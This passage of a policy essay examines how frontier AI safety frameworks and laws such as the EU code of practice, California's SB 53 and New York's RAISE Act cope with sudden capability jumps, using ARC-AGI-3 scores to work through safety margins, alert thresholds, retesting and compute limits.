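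Adjusting to the rate of progress works if progress speeds up gradually, but it would have been misleading on ARC-AGI-3. Two new models scored below the launch record, which suggested that progress had stalled. The next record was 15 times the launch record.

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it first checks whether abilities have changed materially, using evidence such as general benchmarks. This saves effort, but scores on a general benchmark can rise smoothly while one dangerous skill jumps. In an earlier version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would also evaluate any of its most powerful models that might show an exceptional increase in ability, but someone would still have to notice the increase.

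Google DeepMind has always left itself some choice in how it responds to an alert. In its first framework, it said it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as building more precise tests, if a model reached the test thresholds before safeguards were ready. Under the 2026 version, it may raise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

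The 2026 version also adds "tracked capability levels", which call for proportionate safeguards against significant harm, a level below severe harm. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these are thresholds in their own right rather than early warnings of the critical ones. They may still give the company more time to prepare, since work on safeguards would start earlier. For biological and similar weapons, though, the tracked and critical levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". The commentary criticizes the company for not explaining the difference, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra time the lower level would provide.

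### What the law requires

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that most of the frameworks rely on test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a sudden jump is a problem for most companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The scores reflect what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do.

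Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. The European Union has come closest to requiring such margins, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that it brings a strong advantage, because regulators presume that signatories who follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act.

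Several of the code's provisions bear directly on sudden jumps. A company that signs agrees to:

- run lighter tests at set trigger points, such as dates, amounts of training computation, or changes in the tools and test-time compute available to the model;
- estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk level it has reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution if it wishes;
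- leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements, for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- update its risk report when new tools, further training or more test-time compute materially change what a model can do.

The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number. Its reference to past accuracy could still constrain companies to some extent. A company that had forecast a score of 27% on a test like ARC-AGI-3 and then saw 62.7% would have to take an error of that size into account next time.

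California and New York rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. According to GovAI, the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

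New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

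Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the act's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same cut-off as in California. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation.

Neither state sets a testing interval or the size of a margin. The fines depend on what a company has promised, so they may discourage precise promises. A regulator could prove much more easily that a company had failed to keep a sixfold buffer than that it had failed to keep an "appropriate" one. The incentive is weak either way, since a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

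### A safety margin in numbers

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but its scores can illustrate how large a margin would need to be. Suppose that danger begins at a score of 50%. The margin has to cover normal growth between tests, normal growth while the developer adds safeguards, and a sudden jump:

margin = monthly growth × (months between tests + months to add safeguards) + largest jump from a change of method

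All the amounts are in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale used earlier to forecast the benchmark. The first two record scores imply growth of 0.80 a month. Assume that the developer tests every three months and needs two months to add safeguards. For the jump, take GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7% to 98.6% when ARC Prize changed the harness, which is 3.7 in log-odds:

0.80 × (3 + 2) + 3.7 = 7.7

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the alert has to go off at log-odds of −7.7, or a score of about 0.045%. All four models that ARC Prize reported at launch scored above that level, and the best scored 0.51%, about eleven times as much. Finishing just the first level of one five-level game, out of 55 games, at normal human speed is worth 0.12%. The alert would therefore go off at almost any sign of ability.

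Growth of 7.7 would take more than nine months at the normal rate, but Astra passed 50% only about five months after the benchmark's launch. No alert based on this benchmark could have given the full notice.

Leaving out the jump gives a more usable alert threshold of 1.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered the alert in July, when it scored 7.8%, a little less than two months before Astra passed 50%. That is almost enough time to add the safeguards. But Sol also scored 95.4% on the public games with the Schema harness, so it could already have been past the danger line when it triggered the alert.

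The alert level also depends heavily on which jump is used. Sol's rise from 13.3% to 95.4% is a jump of 4.9 on the scale, which would put the alert at 0.014%. Astra's rise from 54.8% to 99.9% at the high reasoning setting is a jump of 6.7, which would put it at 0.002%. The last figure is so low partly because the scale magnifies tiny differences near 100%.

A margin alone cannot absorb jumps of this size unless the alert is on nearly all the time. Other measures can reduce the margin needed:

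| Measures in place | Margin | Alert score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 0.045% |
| Monthly tests | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Safeguards ready in advance | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Tests already use the better harness | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| All three | 0.8 | 31% |

In this example, having safeguards ready saves two months, the same as testing monthly. The last two rows assume that nobody finds an even better harness.

### Testing again, and testing with better tools

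The simplest response to a new harness is to run the tests again. The EU code requires a company to do this before release if it materially changes the model itself. When others make a change, the company first has to find out about it. For example, OpenAI changed its own settings for ARC-AGI-3, but outside developers built Schema.

Companies that run models on their own servers can look for such changes in how customers use them. In July 2026, companies that had signed the EU code discussed this with the Commission's AI Office, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Data on real use could add to what companies learn from tests before release. It would help little with open-weight models, because people can run them where the developer cannot see how they are used.

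Retesting also takes time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most full evaluations, and at the ARC-AGI-3 rate a score would rise by about 0.7 in log-odds in that time. Companies cannot give every new tool a full evaluation, so they need quick tests to pick out the changes that need one.

Testing with the best available harness from the start avoids some of this delay. The EU code requires testers to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse a model and the tools the model is likely to have in normal use. Google DeepMind also tries to test with the software and test-time compute that people will probably add.

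This improves on a wider margin only because a better harness helps some models more than others. If it added 3.7 to every model's score, lowering the alert by 3.7 would set it off at the same moment. OpenAI's two settings added 1.4 to Sol's log-odds on the public games, while a similar change added 3.7 to Astra's on the semi-private ones. A developer that applied Sol's gain to Astra would have left far too small a margin.

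The drawback is that the best harness today may not be the best one next year. Results on a few tasks can also mislead. The Duke harness let Claude Opus 4.6 master one ARC-AGI-3 game but didn't help it on another, so a tester who tried only the second game would have dismissed the harness. In cyber tests, a harness that draws out a model's full hacking ability is also a tool for attackers, so the testers have to protect it.

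### Acting without proof, or on pace

Developers can also add safeguards as soon as they cannot rule out danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. This approach works well for sudden jumps because it does not depend on a forecast. If a new model passes all the easy tests, the developer loses its evidence of safety, which is reason enough to add the safeguards.

After a while, though, every new model may be in doubt. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026, its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, which left the level of risk unclear. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such trials end.

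A company can put up with unnecessary safeguards on its own models, but competitors and legislators want better evidence before they accept the drawbacks. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it found that it could not make a strong case to them while it was uncertain itself.

A trigger based on the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI research, doesn't require a test for a particular danger. It can also show developers that the growth rate they assumed in their safety margins is out of date. But it can give no warning of a jump when a change of method follows a period of slow progress. OpenAI's GPT models had gained only 1.25 points a year on ARC-AGI-1 before o3, so a trigger based on that pace would not have gone off until after the jump.

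### Safeguards before they are needed

Preparing safeguards in advance protects against a jump even if nobody predicted it. It also makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the developer can switch the safeguards on without stopping work. Anthropic credits its early policy with pushing it to build better classifiers for weapons-related content, and it introduced its stricter safeguards at a reasonable cost.

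Karnofsky argues that if a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can add it once a risk seems even somewhat plausible. In his view, if-then promises are for safeguards that are expensive or take long preparation, such as strong protection against theft of the model's weights. By this reasoning, a developer should need thresholds less as it makes more of its safeguards cheap to use.

But nobody can fully prepare for abilities that do not exist yet. Google DeepMind says it may wait to choose specific safeguards until a model reaches the level that requires them, because it cannot always predict what will be appropriate. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Some protections are also more than any one company can provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was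 "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Stelling and colleagues still want companies to specify safeguards in advance, because a dangerous ability may arrive before companies have time to design them. The two positions are easier to reconcile when the level is close. A company can build classifiers and test its security for the next level while admitting that its plans for later levels are rough.

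A company can prepare for dangers it has not foreseen by keeping enough money and flexible enough contracts to pause while it responds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay before a release. But the ability to pause helps only if a company is willing to use it, and rivals that keep going will make that harder.

### Limits on computation and outright bans

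A limit on training computation doesn't require testing a model's abilities, so inspectors could check it before training begins. The EU's AI Act uses computation less strictly, to decide which models get extra scrutiny. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A fixed compute limit becomes less strict as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halves about every eight months. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow eight times as much effective compute by the end. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter described another problem with the 10²⁵ threshold. They had expected the extra duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

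A limit on training would also have done little about several of the jumps. AlphaFold 2 used modest computation for its time. The smallest version of Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% on MATH, while PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 8.8%, both with a single answer per problem. On ARC-AGI-3, a new harness raised scores without any training. But slower growth in training computation would still slow ordinary progress.

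The strictest option is to ban certain uses or abilities, as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to do by the end of 2026. A ban on a use, such as giving an AI system authority over nuclear weapons, does not depend on forecasting.

A ban on an ability needs its own safety margin. Suppose nobody may build a model that scores above 50% on a test of some dangerous ability. If jumps are as large as on ARC-AGI-3, developers would have to stop at 0.045%. The ban would cover almost any progress on that skill, including progress that defenders or doctors might want. If developers stopped at a higher score, a single training run or a new harness could accidentally take them past 50%. Governments would therefore need a rule for what happens to a model that has already passed the limit, like Anthropic's 2023 procedure for locking down the weights and considering deletion.

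### The case against planning for jumps

Most progress in AI looks fairly smooth, so frameworks that plan for sudden jumps may impose a large burden for little benefit. AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years of progress in either of the AI trends it studied. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025 came within a point of the result. Epoch AI's combined index rose faster after April 2024, but its rise since then fits a straight line well.

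This evidence is less reassuring for safety frameworks than it sounds. AI Impacts looks for jumps of at least ten years' progress, while developers usually need months of warning. AlexNet was only about two and a half years ahead of its trend, but a comparable advance on a dangerous task would use up any margin a developer is likely to leave. An average over many benchmarks can also stay smooth while one ability jumps.

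Frequent false alarms are a more serious objection. Staff who see an alert for every new model may stop taking alerts seriously. A company may also resist declaring that a model has crossed a threshold if the consequences are severe. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Reaching the higher thresholds could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to say it had reached them. A larger margin would trigger those measures sooner and strengthen the incentive.

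Developers can reduce this problem by making the first response mild. They could respond to an early alert with extra testing and closer monitoring, and halt only after stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's proportionate safeguards for its lower levels follow this approach. A company then has less to lose from a false alarm, though a mild response may be too weak if the jump is real.

How much a developer should spend on planning for sudden jumps depends on numbers nobody knows well. Under Karnofsky's test, the expected damage that safeguards prevent should exceed their cost plus the benefits lost when they delay or restrict useful AI. In the ARC-AGI-3 illustration, allowing for a jump of 3.7 means adding safeguards about 4.6 months earlier.

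Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a jump during those months, and a 1% chance that a jump without safeguards leads to a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $20 million, which would justify spending about $4.3 million a month. That might pay for better monitoring and classifiers, but it is far less than the cost of halting development at a large AI company. If the chance of catastrophe after a jump were 50%, the justified spending would be about $217 million a month, and a temporary halt would be much easier to defend.
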